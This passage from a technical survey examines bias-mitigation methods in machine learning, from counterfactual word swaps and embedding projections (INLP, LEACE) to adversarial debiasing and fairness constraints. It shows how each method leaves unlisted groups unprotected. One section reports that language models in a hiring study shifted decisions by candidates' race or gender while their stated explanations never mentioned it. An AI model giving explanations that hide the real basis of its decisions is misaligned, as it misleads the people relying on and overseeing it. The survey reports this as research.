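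The penalty therefore offers unlisted words some protection, but not much. Even that may be fragile, since when Garg and colleagues applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments, it slightly increased the held-out gap, to 0.095. The test also used only twelve held-out words from one random split, and the classifier was a small network by today's standards, so a current model might generalise better. But the test was fairly easy, because the held-out words were the same kind of word as the listed ones and came from the same list, while many unlisted groups have no single word at all. The test also didn't measure whether correcting a whole attribute, such as gender, helps with another, such as religion.

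Being off the list was sometimes an advantage. After blinding, the sentences about gay, straight, Jewish and Muslim people all scored 0.61, because the placeholder had picked up the bad associations of the terms it replaced. "Some people are Christian", which used a word held out of the list, scored 0.16. Blinding had made the listed groups equal to one another but left them much worse off than an unlisted one. The penalty avoided this gap, and all five sentences scored 0.13 or 0.14.

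Equal scores can also be wrong for groups on the list. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier that must treat them alike will either miss the insult or flag the harmless phrase. With the heaviest penalty for unequal scores, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the untreated one had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of them were toxic because of which group they mentioned. It also caught 20 that the untreated one had missed, but none of those were toxic for that reason. Anyone who swaps words to avoid flagging harmless comments should check that the system still recognises attacks.

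Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, also tested how well a short list works for words outside it. They started with ten pairs and used word embeddings to find more, accepting two words as a pair if their nearest neighbours overlapped enough. They then measured the same kind of gap over the longer list. For a toxicity classifier, the gap was 0.0084 without augmentation, 0.0086 after augmentation with the ten pairs and 0.0045 after augmentation with the longer list. On a much smaller set of hate speech data, the ten pairs reduced the gap from 0.067 to 0.057, and the longer list reduced it to 0.031. The comparison favours the longer list because that model was trained on the words in the test, but it also shows that most of the benefit went to words used in training.

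### Longer lists and automatic rewriting

If groups missing from the list get little protection, the natural response is to make the list longer. Wadhwa and colleagues' method adds pairs automatically. It takes little effort but is unreliable, and its results include africa–zimbabwe and she–person. It also searches only near the words it starts from. The ten original pairs cover gender, race, religion, sexual orientation, politics and places. Neither they nor the sample of new pairs printed in the paper covers disability, age or caste.

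HolisticBias is a much more careful attempt, though its purpose is to measure bias. Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *I'm sorry to hear that*, collected 594 descriptors, such as "Deaf" and "Asian-American", under 13 headings. They started with their own suggestions, added related words from embeddings and a dictionary database, then asked more than two dozen people, including members of several of the communities concerned, what was missing or wrong. Combining the descriptors with nouns such as "grandmother" and 26 templates produced about 460,000 sentences. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) still ranked it among the most comprehensive collections and singled out its coverage of neurodiversity, social class and language background.

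The longer list revealed problems that a list of races and genders would have missed. When a user introduced himself as an autistic dad, the chatbot BlenderBot 2.0 replied that it was sorry to hear that. It replied the same way to a woman who was hard of hearing. Finding a bias this way is easier than removing it, since a preliminary attempt to correct another chatbot lowered one measure of how much its style varied with the descriptor only from 3.04 to 2.66.

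People still chose the 13 headings, the descriptors and the contributors, and the terms are in American English. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that choosing and grouping terms adopts a taxonomy that can exclude people, so they invite additions. This makes the list easier to correct, but someone has to know about the project and propose the missing word. Each sentence also contains only one descriptor, so the collection has sentences about Deaf grandmothers but none about Deaf Asian-American grandmothers.

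Another approach keeps the list but improves the rewriting. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) paid people to produce 98,583 rewrites, a dataset called PANDA, and trained a model on them. A program picks a listed word from a text and a new value for its attribute, such as a different age, and the model rewrites the whole passage to fit. When it changed a narrator's age from eleven to twenty, it also changed "boys my age" to "men my age". Qian and colleagues report that language models trained on rewritten text were usually fairer and performed as well as before.

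This would deal with the Spinster of Science but not with the Dalit applicant. The program still looks for words in a dictionary that covers only gender, race or ethnicity, and age. Race has six values from the US census, including the same broad "Asian" category as New York's hiring audits. Gender has three values, which is an improvement on pairs, but the third is "non-binary/underspecified". It groups non-binary people with anyone whose gender a text does not mention, so a rewrite can fill the category without describing any non-binary people.

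Tokpo and Calders found that Hall Maudslay and colleagues' dictionary lacked "herself", so a sentence about Laura became one about Anthony "teaching herself" to program. FairFlow instead builds its dictionary from one pair supplied by the user, such as she–he. A classifier finds other words in a large body of text that seem to belong on either side of the pair, and a second model generates a partner for each. Other models repair the swapped sentences, which then become training examples for a final rewriting model.

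The learned dictionary worked almost as well as the handmade one for classifying people's careers. The difference in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.133 to 0.057, compared with 0.055 for the handmade dictionary. It did less well on toxic comments, reducing the difference from 0.120 to 0.040, compared with 0.010 for the handmade one. The learned dictionary also reproduces the assumptions of the text it comes from. It contains sensible pairs such as soprano–tenor, but also human–female, as if "human" were a word for men.

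That single pair of words now sets the categories, fixing both the attribute and its two values. For religion, Tokpo and Calders tried Catholic and Muslim, which leaves out Hindus and atheists. The language model that FairFlow uses also splits words missing from its vocabulary into pieces, and the dictionary skips any word split this way, which probably excludes rarer terms for people. For names, FairFlow instead uses the matching method that Hall Maudslay and colleagues built from American records.

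More recent rewriting methods have improved the language without covering more groups. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) swaps words from a gender list, then has a larger model rephrase the result with more context. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, originally ranked a meaningful continuation above a meaningless one in 77.5% of tests. That share fell to 69.6% with plain swaps, but only to 75.3% with rephrasing, and GPT-2 also chose stereotypes slightly less often with rephrasing. The paper deals mainly with binary gender and leaves non-binary people, intersectional groups and other attributes to future work.

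Adding words may not be enough to extend Parihar and colleagues' method. Before training, they discard the 30% of rewritten sentences for which the smaller model has the highest uncertainty about meaning. They accept that this may remove useful complex examples. It might also remove more sentences about groups that rarely appear in the smaller model's existing training data, which are the sentences it most needs to be trained on.

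An instruction in ordinary language can replace the word list. To test a toxicity classifier, Fryer and colleagues gave a large language model comments from an internet forum, with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". The model changed indirect references as well as labels, turning a comment about Muslim women and headscarves into one about Jewish men and yarmulkes. Human raters accepted 58.5% of its rewrites of comments about Islam, but only 36.4% of those about transgender people. A current model would probably do better.

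Unlike a word pair, an instruction can describe a group that has no name, such as people who arrived by boat, but someone still has to think of the group and find texts about it. Fryer and colleagues relied on a dataset in which paid workers had already marked which identities each comment mentioned. They used four of those identities: Muslim, Jewish, transgender, and gay or lesbian. They chose these because all four groups face a lot of abuse online and because the raters knew enough about them to judge the rewrites. The raters were three of the researchers, all white citizens of Western countries.

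## Bias directions and subspaces

Word-swap augmentation changes a model's training text. Bias-subspace methods instead remove directions from the vectors that a trained model uses to represent text.

### From words to vectors

In a word embedding, words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a popular embedding trained on Google News articles, which represents each of 3 million words and phrases with 300 numbers. The differences between these vectors also carry meaning. "Man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", so a program can complete "man is to king as woman is to ..." by arithmetic. For "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ...", the same arithmetic gave "homemaker".

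Language models also turn text into vectors. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model then uses the surrounding text to compute a new vector for every token. Researchers call these vectors activations. Averaging them gives one vector for a whole text, such as a job application.

The dot product h · g measures how far a vector h extends along a direction g of length 1. It multiplies each number in h by the matching number in g and adds the results.

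### Removing a gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues removed gender in four steps.

1. They chose ten defining pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male.
2. They took the difference between the two vectors in each pair. The ten differences were not identical, partly because words have other senses, as in "man the station".
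3. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction, g, accounted for most of the variation.
4. They subtracted the part of each neutral word, such as "nurse", that lay along g, and rescaled what was left to length 1.

The subtraction is

h′ = h − (h · g)g

and the new vector has no component along g, because h′ · g = h · g − h · g = 0.

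The ten pairs are the most important list here, and since all of them contrast women with men, the method has no direction for non-binary people. Bolukbasi and colleagues needed two more lists. One contained words that should keep their gender, such as "queen" and "father". They used dictionary definitions to pick 218 such words out of about 26,000, a choice they call subjective, and then used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 words in the full vocabulary. The other list contained pairs such as grandmother–grandfather, which they adjusted so that "babysit" would be equally close to both words.

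They then had US crowd-workers judge 150 analogies that the embedding produced for she–he. The share of analogies that at least half the workers found stereotyped fell from 19% before the correction to 6% afterwards. The embedding did about as well as before on standard tests of word similarity.

The same embedding contained racial stereotypes, which Bolukbasi and colleagues left to future work. Along the direction from "minorities" to "whites", the occupations at the "whites" end included parliamentarian, chancellor and lawyer, and those at the "minorities" end included butler, footballer, socialite and crooner. The ten gender pairs were not designed to remove this pattern, but using them could still have altered it.

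### How removing one attribute changes another

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, the gender direction is g = (1, 0), and an attribute nobody listed, such as age, lies along r = (0.6, 0.8). Removing g sets the first number to zero. The table shows the effect on three invented words.

| h | h′, after removing g | Component along r before | Component along r after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.4 | 0.8 |
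| (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |

The correction was aimed only at gender, yet the first word lost over 40% of its age component and the second word's became four times as large. In general,

h′ · r = h · r − (h · g)(g · r)

The last term is the unintended change. It is zero for every word only if g · r = 0, which means that the two directions are perpendicular. Here g · r is 0.6. (Rescaling the vectors to length 1 afterwards affects even perpendicular directions, because it stretches everything that is left.)

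Removing gender can shrink or widen the age gaps between words. The first two words started 1.2 apart along r and ended up equal. The third started 0.4 ahead of the second and ended 0.8 behind it, so that gap reversed and doubled in size. The part of r that does not overlap with g remains, and a program could still use it to tell older people from younger ones.

How much this matters in practice depends on how far real attributes overlap. The directions for gender, race, age and class are not random, because people write about these attributes together. Two random directions in 300 dimensions would be almost perpendicular, with a typical dot product of about 0.06 in size. In the Google News embedding, "socialite" was among the occupations closest to "she" and among those closest to "minorities", which hints at an overlap, though a single word can't establish one. Researchers call it spillover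 when an intervention aimed at one attribute changes another, and they have since measured it in language models.

### More than two groups

A pair can contrast only two groups. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, replaced the pairs with larger sets, so that a set for religion might contain church, synagogue and mosque. They subtracted each set's average from its members, applied principal component analysis as before, and kept the first k directions instead of only one. These directions, b₁ to bₖ, form a bias subspace, and the correction removes all of them:

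h′ = h − (h · b₁)b₁ − … − (h · bₖ)bₖ

They tried this on an embedding trained on about 56 million sentences by American Reddit users. The embedding had produced analogies linking Jews with greed and Black people with homelessness. They measured the average distance between words for groups and words for stereotypes, where 1 means the two are unrelated. The average rose from 0.859 to 0.934 for religion and from 0.892 to 0.925 for race.

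The words for religion came from research on stereotypes of Christians, Jews and Muslims, and those for race from research on white, Black and Asian Americans. The method therefore leaves in place any difference between Hindus or atheists and Christians in the embedding, except where it overlaps with the directions removed. A fourth word could easily be added to each set, since the method allows sets of any size, but someone has to choose the word. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that lists based on American research may not suit other countries.

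### Bias that survives the correction

Even the listed attribute, gender, mostly survives the correction. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested Bolukbasi and colleagues' corrected embedding on the 500 words that had originally leaned furthest towards "she" and the 500 furthest towards "he". A program sorted these words into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original leaning for 99.9% of the words before the correction and 92.5% after it.

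They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and had it guess the leaning of 4,000 others. Debiasing lowered its accuracy only from 98.25% to 88.88%. The drop was even smaller, from 98.65% to 96.53%, for a second embedding, whose developers had tried to confine gender to one number during training so that users could discard it.

The correction fails because it barely changes the distances between neutral words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbours are still words like "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens CVs could learn to prefer men from such words, without using any explicitly gendered ones.

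As with word swaps, some of what remains is harmless, since words such as "bra" and "breastfeeding" belong near each other in any good embedding. But a classifier is still right almost nine times out of ten, so the embedding must contain plenty of information about gender.

### Erasing what a linear classifier can use

Later methods set a stricter goal, called linear guardedness, which requires that no linear classifier can recover the attribute from the vectors. A linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works towards this goal in rounds. Instead of word pairs, it needs labelled vectors, such as those for biographies marked with the subject's gender.

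1. Developers train a linear classifier to predict the label.
2. They project every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, which consists of all the directions that make no difference to its score. For an attribute with two values, this removes one direction.
3. They train a new classifier on the projected vectors. It often still beats guessing, because several directions can each encode part of an attribute.
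4. They repeat the process until a new classifier does no better than chance.

Many rounds of INLP may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds with a single projection that removed the direction between the average vectors of the two groups. The single projection removed gender information about as well and changed the rest of the embedding less, although INLP did better on one standard test of word associations. Removing fewer directions should also be safer for unlisted attributes, since each removed direction may overlap with an unlisted attribute.

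*LEACE* (2023) reaches linear guardedness exactly, with a formula instead of repeated training. It makes the covariance between the vectors and the label zero, which for two groups means giving them the same average vector. If the vectors vary in every direction, the formula is

x′ = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors, and W rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. P projects onto the part of the rescaled space that is correlated with the label, and W⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, P projects onto at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. Among corrections of this general form that achieve linear guardedness, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the vectors.

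That change can still affect unlisted attributes. With two groups, LEACE shifts each vector parallel to the line between the group averages, which also changes any attribute whose direction is not perpendicular to that line, as in the example with g and r.

Developers need labels to fit LEACE but not to apply it. A lender could fit it on a sample of people who had stated their sex, then use it on applicants who had not. This makes LEACE more practical than methods that need a label for every person, but it does not help with attributes that nobody has recorded.

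The "perfect linear concept erasure" in LEACE's subtitle applies only to linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier may still recover the concept. Suppose one number in the vector is 0 for every man, 1 for half the women and −1 for the other half. The average is 0 for both men and women, so a linear classifier learns nothing from this number, but a more flexible one can identify every woman. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to remove this kind of nonlinear information by using neural networks in place of INLP's linear classifiers.

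Groups with equal averages overall can also differ within part of the data. Suppose the number is 1 for women who repay their loans and −1 for women who default, and the reverse for men. If the four groups are the same size, women and men both average 0, yet among people who repay, you can tell everyone's sex from the number. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore considers a stricter condition that must hold separately within each outcome of the task.

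INLP and LEACE protect only the labeled attribute. Labeling vectors by sex gives no guarantee about age, and labeling them "Christian" or "Muslim" gives none about Hindus. Developers can also label combined groups, such as Black women, if the data contain enough members of those groups.

### Hiring decisions by language models

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether removing directions makes a language model's decisions fairer. They gave models real CVs from information technology workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. Each CV came in versions that differed only in details, such as the name and pronouns, that signalled whether the candidate was Black or white and female or male. The prompt also contained one of four instructions not to discriminate.

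With short, simple prompts, these instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as the employer's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. They occurred in leading commercial models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and in smaller models with downloadable weights.

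The models' explanations gave no sign of this. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but never mentioned either as a reason. Reading a model's explanations is therefore unlikely to reveal a bias against an unlisted group.

To correct the bias, Karvonen and Marks took artificial descriptions of decisions, such as whether to hire someone or give them credit, and averaged each model's activations for white and Black people and for men and women. The differences between these averages gave them one direction for race and one for gender at every layer. They did not set the component along each direction to zero, because in early trials this left some models unable to give a valid answer. They moved it to the midpoint between the two groups:

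v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is an activation, u is the direction and b is the midpoint. They applied this at every token and every layer while the model read and answered.

In the four models with downloadable weights, the remaining gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5 points. The correction also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni network, even though the directions came from other texts with more explicit clues. This is an advantage over word swaps, which miss any clue not on the list. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which Karvonen and Marks cite, only halved the racial bias in two smaller models and worked poorly when the prompts were worded differently. Success may therefore depend on the model and the method.

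The correction lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, it raised one model's average acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0% and lowered another's from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the removal of bias. But closing a 12-point gap between two groups of equal size by raising the lower one would lift the average by only 6 points, so the 13.5-point rise probably has other causes too. Karvonen and Marks did not measure how the extra acceptances were distributed by age, disability or any other attribute.

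They tested only Black and white candidates who were women or men, and they list other racial groups, non-binary people, age, pregnancy and disability as gaps. For an Asian candidate, the correction would set one component of the activations halfway between the Black and white averages and leave in place anything else in the activations that marked the candidate as Asian.

The instructions in the prompts covered more people. One mentioned pregnancy, and another listed race, gender, age and political orientation and then added "other demographic characteristics". A developer can write such a phrase without preparing any examples, whereas every new direction needs its own set of contrasting examples. But the instructions stopped working once the prompts became realistic.

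### Warmth and competence instead of groups

In *Social-Group-Agnostic Bias Mitigation via the Stereotype Content Model*, Omrani, Ziabari and colleagues (2023) tried to correct bias without naming any group. They relied on the stereotype content model, a social psychology theory in which people judge groups on two scales, competence and warmth (which includes friendliness and trustworthiness). If stereotypes mostly place groups on these scales, removing the scales from neutral words should weaken stereotypes about every group, including groups the developer never thought of.

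The method works like Bolukbasi and colleagues' but uses different word pairs. For word embeddings, Omrani and colleagues used 15 pairs for each scale, such as sociable–unsociable and able–unable. They then ranked professions by how close each one was to each group being compared, such as women and men, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the professions come in the same order for each group.

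| Correction | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Plain projection, pairs for that attribute | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Plain projection, warmth and competence | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Partial projection, pairs for that attribute | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Partial projection, warmth and competence | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Plain projection subtracts the part of a word's vector h that lies along the bias direction g, giving h − (h · g)g. Partial projection is meant to remove more from a word like "nurse" than from a word like "woman", which is gendered by definition. With partial projection, correcting for warmth and competence did almost as well as using pairs chosen for the attribute in question. It also did less damage than correcting for gender, race and age together. Accuracy on one analogy test fell from 0.39 to 0.29 with warmth and competence, and to 0.25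 with the three lists of group words.

With plain projection, however, warmth and competence barely helped with age, while age pairs doubled the correlation. Much of the success may therefore come from the partial formula rather than the choice of scales. As Omrani and colleagues define it, that formula also adds the average of the defining words to every vector, which could by itself make the rankings agree by giving all words something in common. Repeating the test with pairs unrelated to people, such as wet–dry, would show how much of the improvement this addition explains.

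On the language model BERT, the results were mixed. One benchmark measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, so the ideal score is 50. After fine-tuning with warmth and competence words, the score improved from 67.6 to 60.2 for religion and from 55.7 to 52.7 for gender, but worsened from 60.4 to 68.6 for race. On a second benchmark, racial stereotyping in the same model fell slightly, from 57.1 to 55.9. Omrani and colleagues warn against treating a low score as proof that bias is gone. The mixed results are a problem for a method whose main promise is to help groups that nobody has tested, because without a test nobody would know whether it had reduced bias against such a group, as it seemed to for religion, or increased it, as it seemed to for race on the first benchmark.

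The method also depends on another list, the neutral words that it separates from warmth and competence. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a list that included "nurse", "CEO" and "terrorist". They suspected that the method helps many groups because these words feature in stereotypes about many groups. With the full list, the religion score improved from 59.9 to 59.3. When they dropped the words most closely tied to religion, it worsened to 60.9 instead. The differences are small, though, and dropping the religion words hurt the gender score about as much as dropping the gender words did. If Guo and colleagues are right, a stereotype that ties Dalits to cleaning sewers would probably survive unless that job were on the list.

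Some stereotypes may not fit the warmth and competence scales at all. Guo and colleagues mention the belief that African Americans are athletic, which is about neither in the usual sense. The belief that Dalits are ritually impure is also hard to place. Omrani and colleagues drew their pairs from dictionaries built partly on stereotypes collected from Americans, although studies in many countries support the theory itself.

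Other researchers who use warmth and competence have gone back to naming groups. *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model* (2022) has developers identify the more marginalised group in each comparison and assumes that the model represents it as cold and incompetent. Kocadag, Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, extended the approach to people who belong to two groups at once. They represented each combination by joining or adding the vectors of a gender word and a race word. With 40 words of each kind, this would give 1,600 combinations, but none would include age, disability or caste.

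## Classifiers and labels for protected attributes

Developers can also use attribute labels while they train a model. Some train a second model to guess the attribute and penalise the first model when the guesses are correct. Others limit the gaps between labelled groups. Either way, they need a label for each person in the training data.

### Training against an adversary

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, trained a model called the predictor to estimate from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained a second model, the adversary, to guess the person's sex from the predictor's output. The method, adversarial debiasing, gives the two models opposed objectives:

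adversary: minimise L_A

predictor: minimise L_P − α × L_A

Here L_P is the predictor's error on income, L_A is the adversary's error on sex, and α sets the weight of L_A relative to L_P. Because of the minus sign, the predictor's objective improves when the adversary guesses badly. Zhang and colleagues also remove any part of each predictor update that would help the adversary.

The adversary's inputs determine the kind of parity. If the adversary receives only the prediction, the predictor has to predict a high income equally often for women and men. If the adversary also receives the person's true income, the prediction must reveal nothing about sex beyond what true income already reveals. This leads to equal error rates, the kind of parity Zhang and colleagues chose.

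| Error | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners predicted to earn more than $50,000 | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners the predictor missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Both gaps nearly closed, and overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But the gaps narrowed mostly because the predictor made more mistakes, wrongly predicting high incomes for more women and missing more high-earning men.

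Deleting the sex column would not have been enough, because another column contains the values "husband" and "wife". The records also include age and five racial categories, but the adversary predicted only sex. Zhang and colleagues give error rates only by sex, so their results don't show whether the predictor became fairer or less fair to Black or older people.

### Limiting the gaps directly

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, write the limit into the training problem. For approval rates, it is

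minimise err(h) subject to |P(approved | a) − P(approved)| ≤ c for every listed group a

where h is the classifier, err(h) is its error rate and c is the largest gap the developer will accept. With c = 0.05, every listed group's approval rate must be within 5 percentage points of the average. (*Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) compares each group with everyone outside it instead, which is stricter for large groups.)

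Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm trains an ordinary classifier, checks which limits the classifier breaks, changes the penalty for mistakes in the affected groups, and trains again. After many rounds, it has a collection of classifiers and picks one at random for each decision. As with LEACE, a lender needs labels for training but not for new applications.

Neither objective contains a term for an unlisted attribute. Suppose the invented lender from the first section refused the 40 older applicants it had approved, and instead approved 40 younger applicants of the same sex. If the number and kind of mistakes stayed the same for each sex, neither objective would change, even though the approval rate for applicants aged 60 and over would fall from 20% to zero.

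People in unlisted groups count towards the overall error, but only in proportion to their numbers, so a model can do badly on a group that makes up 2% of the data without raising the overall error much. Spillover can also make results worse for these groups, as often happened in the earlier studies that *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reviews. A developer could add a second adversary or more limits for age or for combined groups, but only with labels for age or for those groups.

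### Recovering an attribute after the adversary fails

An attribute may remain in a network's internal vectors even when the adversary does no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested for this using tweets. They trained small neural networks to predict either whether a tweet was positive or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to guess the author's race, gender or age from the network's internal vector for the tweet. After training, they froze the network and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to guess the attribute from the same vectors. Each attribute had two equally common values, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

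| Main task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary in training | Attacker's accuracy, adversary in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary scored around 50% in every case. For race and sentiment it scored 49.0%, while an attacker of identical design scored 56.0% on the same data and 59.7% on new tweets. Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over chance for race and sentiment, but less than a quarter of it for age and gender.

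Elazar and Goldberg suspect that rare words are part of the cause. A word that mostly one group uses may appear too rarely in training for the adversary to have much effect on it, and the tweets that attackers consistently got right did contain rarer words. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy for race and sentiment to 54.8%, but no setting worked best for every attribute. They recommend always testing with a separately trained classifier, but that test also needs labels, so nobody can run it for an unlisted attribute.

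Recent results are mixed. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that adversarial training brought the score for recovering a sensitive attribute down to 0.542, where 0.5 is chance, but that test used a linear classifier. *FairSplit* (2026), which separates an embedding into "fair" and "sensitive" parts, found that a linear classifier was sometimes near chance on the fair part but that a more flexible one recovered the attribute in every setting.

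The result can also depend on which vector one tests. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B to summarise hospital records, with an adversary guessing the patient's race from the vector for the prompt's last token. Race could then be recovered from that vector with 20.3% accuracy, where chance is 20% for five racial categories. Accuracy was only 23.0% after ordinary training, so there had been little to remove. It was still about 32% from the average of all the prompt's vectors, and training against an adversary that used this average barely helped. Liu and colleagues call removing several attributes at once an open problem.

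Removing the attribute completely might not be desirable anyway. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out that if 60% of men and 30% of women in some data really have the outcome, a model that predicts it equally often for both must make mistakes, and the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points. On Dutch data in which the researchers had deliberately widened such a difference, making the vectors nearly independent of the group raised the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31. Matching the vectors only among people with the same outcome lowered the gap to 0.03. A classifier's ability to recover an attribute therefore doesn't prove unfair treatment, although it means a later model could use the attribute.

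### Guessing missing labels

*Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) compares three ways to get labels for a protected attribute when the data lack them: asking people, paying workers to label people, and predicting the attribute statistically. Asking gives the most accurate labels, but many people don't answer. Prediction is the least reliable method on its own, yet it is extremely common because it is cheap and because many laws forbid asking people about the attribute but not predicting it.

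A standard method for names and addresses in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which calculates

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a postcode area is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Someone with that surname who lives there has a 75% chance of being Black. The method can return only the six race and ethnicity categories it takes from the census, so it cannot identify caste even when a surname reveals it.

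Labels assigned from faces record how a person looks to a worker or a program. They cannot be used to determine sexual orientation, and programs that infer gender from faces often misclassify transgender and non-binary people.

Labels for text have similar problems. Elazar and Goldberg took their race labels from a program that inferred race from where people tweeted and the words they used. They kept only people the program classified with more than 80% confidence, and used African-American English as a stand-in for being Black. A Black person who tweeted in standard English could therefore be labeled white. For gender, annotators checked each person's name and photograph and discarded unclear cases, which probably removed some of the people a two-gender system serves worst.

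### An audit with two genders

Suppose a lender does not know its applicants' gender and guesses it with a classifier that can only output "woman" or "man". Of 1,000 applicants, 40 are non-binary. The classifier labels 20 of them as women and 20 as men, and it labels everyone else correctly.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 480 | 288 | 60% |
| Men | 480 | 288 | 60% |
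| Non-binary people | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Labelled "woman" | 500 | 293 | 58.6% |
| Labelled "man" | 500 | 293 | 58.6% |

The audit uses only the last two rows, each of which includes five of the ten approved non-binary applicants, and finds equal approval rates. Yet the lender's approval rate for non-binary people is 35 percentage points lower than for anyone else. They make up 4% of each labelled group, so their low rate lowers each group's average by only 1.4 points.

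A less even split would not help much. If the classifier labelled all 40 as men, the audit would show approval rates of 60% for women and 57.3% for men. A lender trying to close this gap would approve more people labelled "man", but 480 of those 520 are men whose approval rate already matched that of women.

### When some labels are wrong

Wang and colleagues worked out how much parity on unreliable labels guarantees for the real groups. If a model meets a limit on the gap for the recorded groups, then for each real group

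gap ≤ limit + γ

where γ measures how far the people recorded as members differ from the real members. If the mistakes leave a group's size unchanged, γ is at most the share of its members with a wrong label. When 10% of Black applicants have the wrong label, a model with perfect parity on paper may still approve Black applicants up to 10 points less often than average. At 30%, the guarantee is too weak to be of much use.

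They also propose two better methods. One requires the limit to hold for every group that could plausibly be the true one, given the recorded group and the error rate. The other, soft group assignment, uses a small second dataset with both true and recorded labels to estimate how they relate. It then requires the limit to hold for every distribution of true labels that fits those estimates.

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on US income data with three racial groups and on Taiwanese credit data with three levels of education, after changing between 10% and 50% of the group labels at random. Ordinary constrained training met its limits for the recorded groups, but violations for the real groups grew as more labels were changed. Both new methods met the limits for the real groups on average at every noise level, but made more prediction errors. Real labeling mistakes are less random.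 A program that guesses race from addresses will more often be wrong about Black people in mostly white areas, and a lender may also treat these people differently.

The guarantee for ordinary training does not help the non-binary applicants above, because all of them are mislabelled. Soft group assignment could in principle include them, since it allows more true groups than recorded ones. From a small survey, the lender might learn that 4% of the people labelled "woman" are non-binary. But it refused 207 people with that label, and all 20 non-binary applicants could be among them. The method has to allow for that worst case, so the lender could satisfy it only by approving almost everyone or almost no one. The survey must also have offered non-binary as an answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods leave the choice of groups to the practitioner.

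### Detecting attributes in pretraining text

Language models learn most of what they know from unlabelled web text. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at IBM built a pipeline to label it automatically.

1. A program finds sentences that contain one of 97 keywords, such as "Asian" or "blind".
2. A small language model checks that the keyword describes a person, to exclude phrases such as "Asian cuisine" and "blind date".
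3. Another small model judges whether the sentence presents that person positively, negatively or neutrally.

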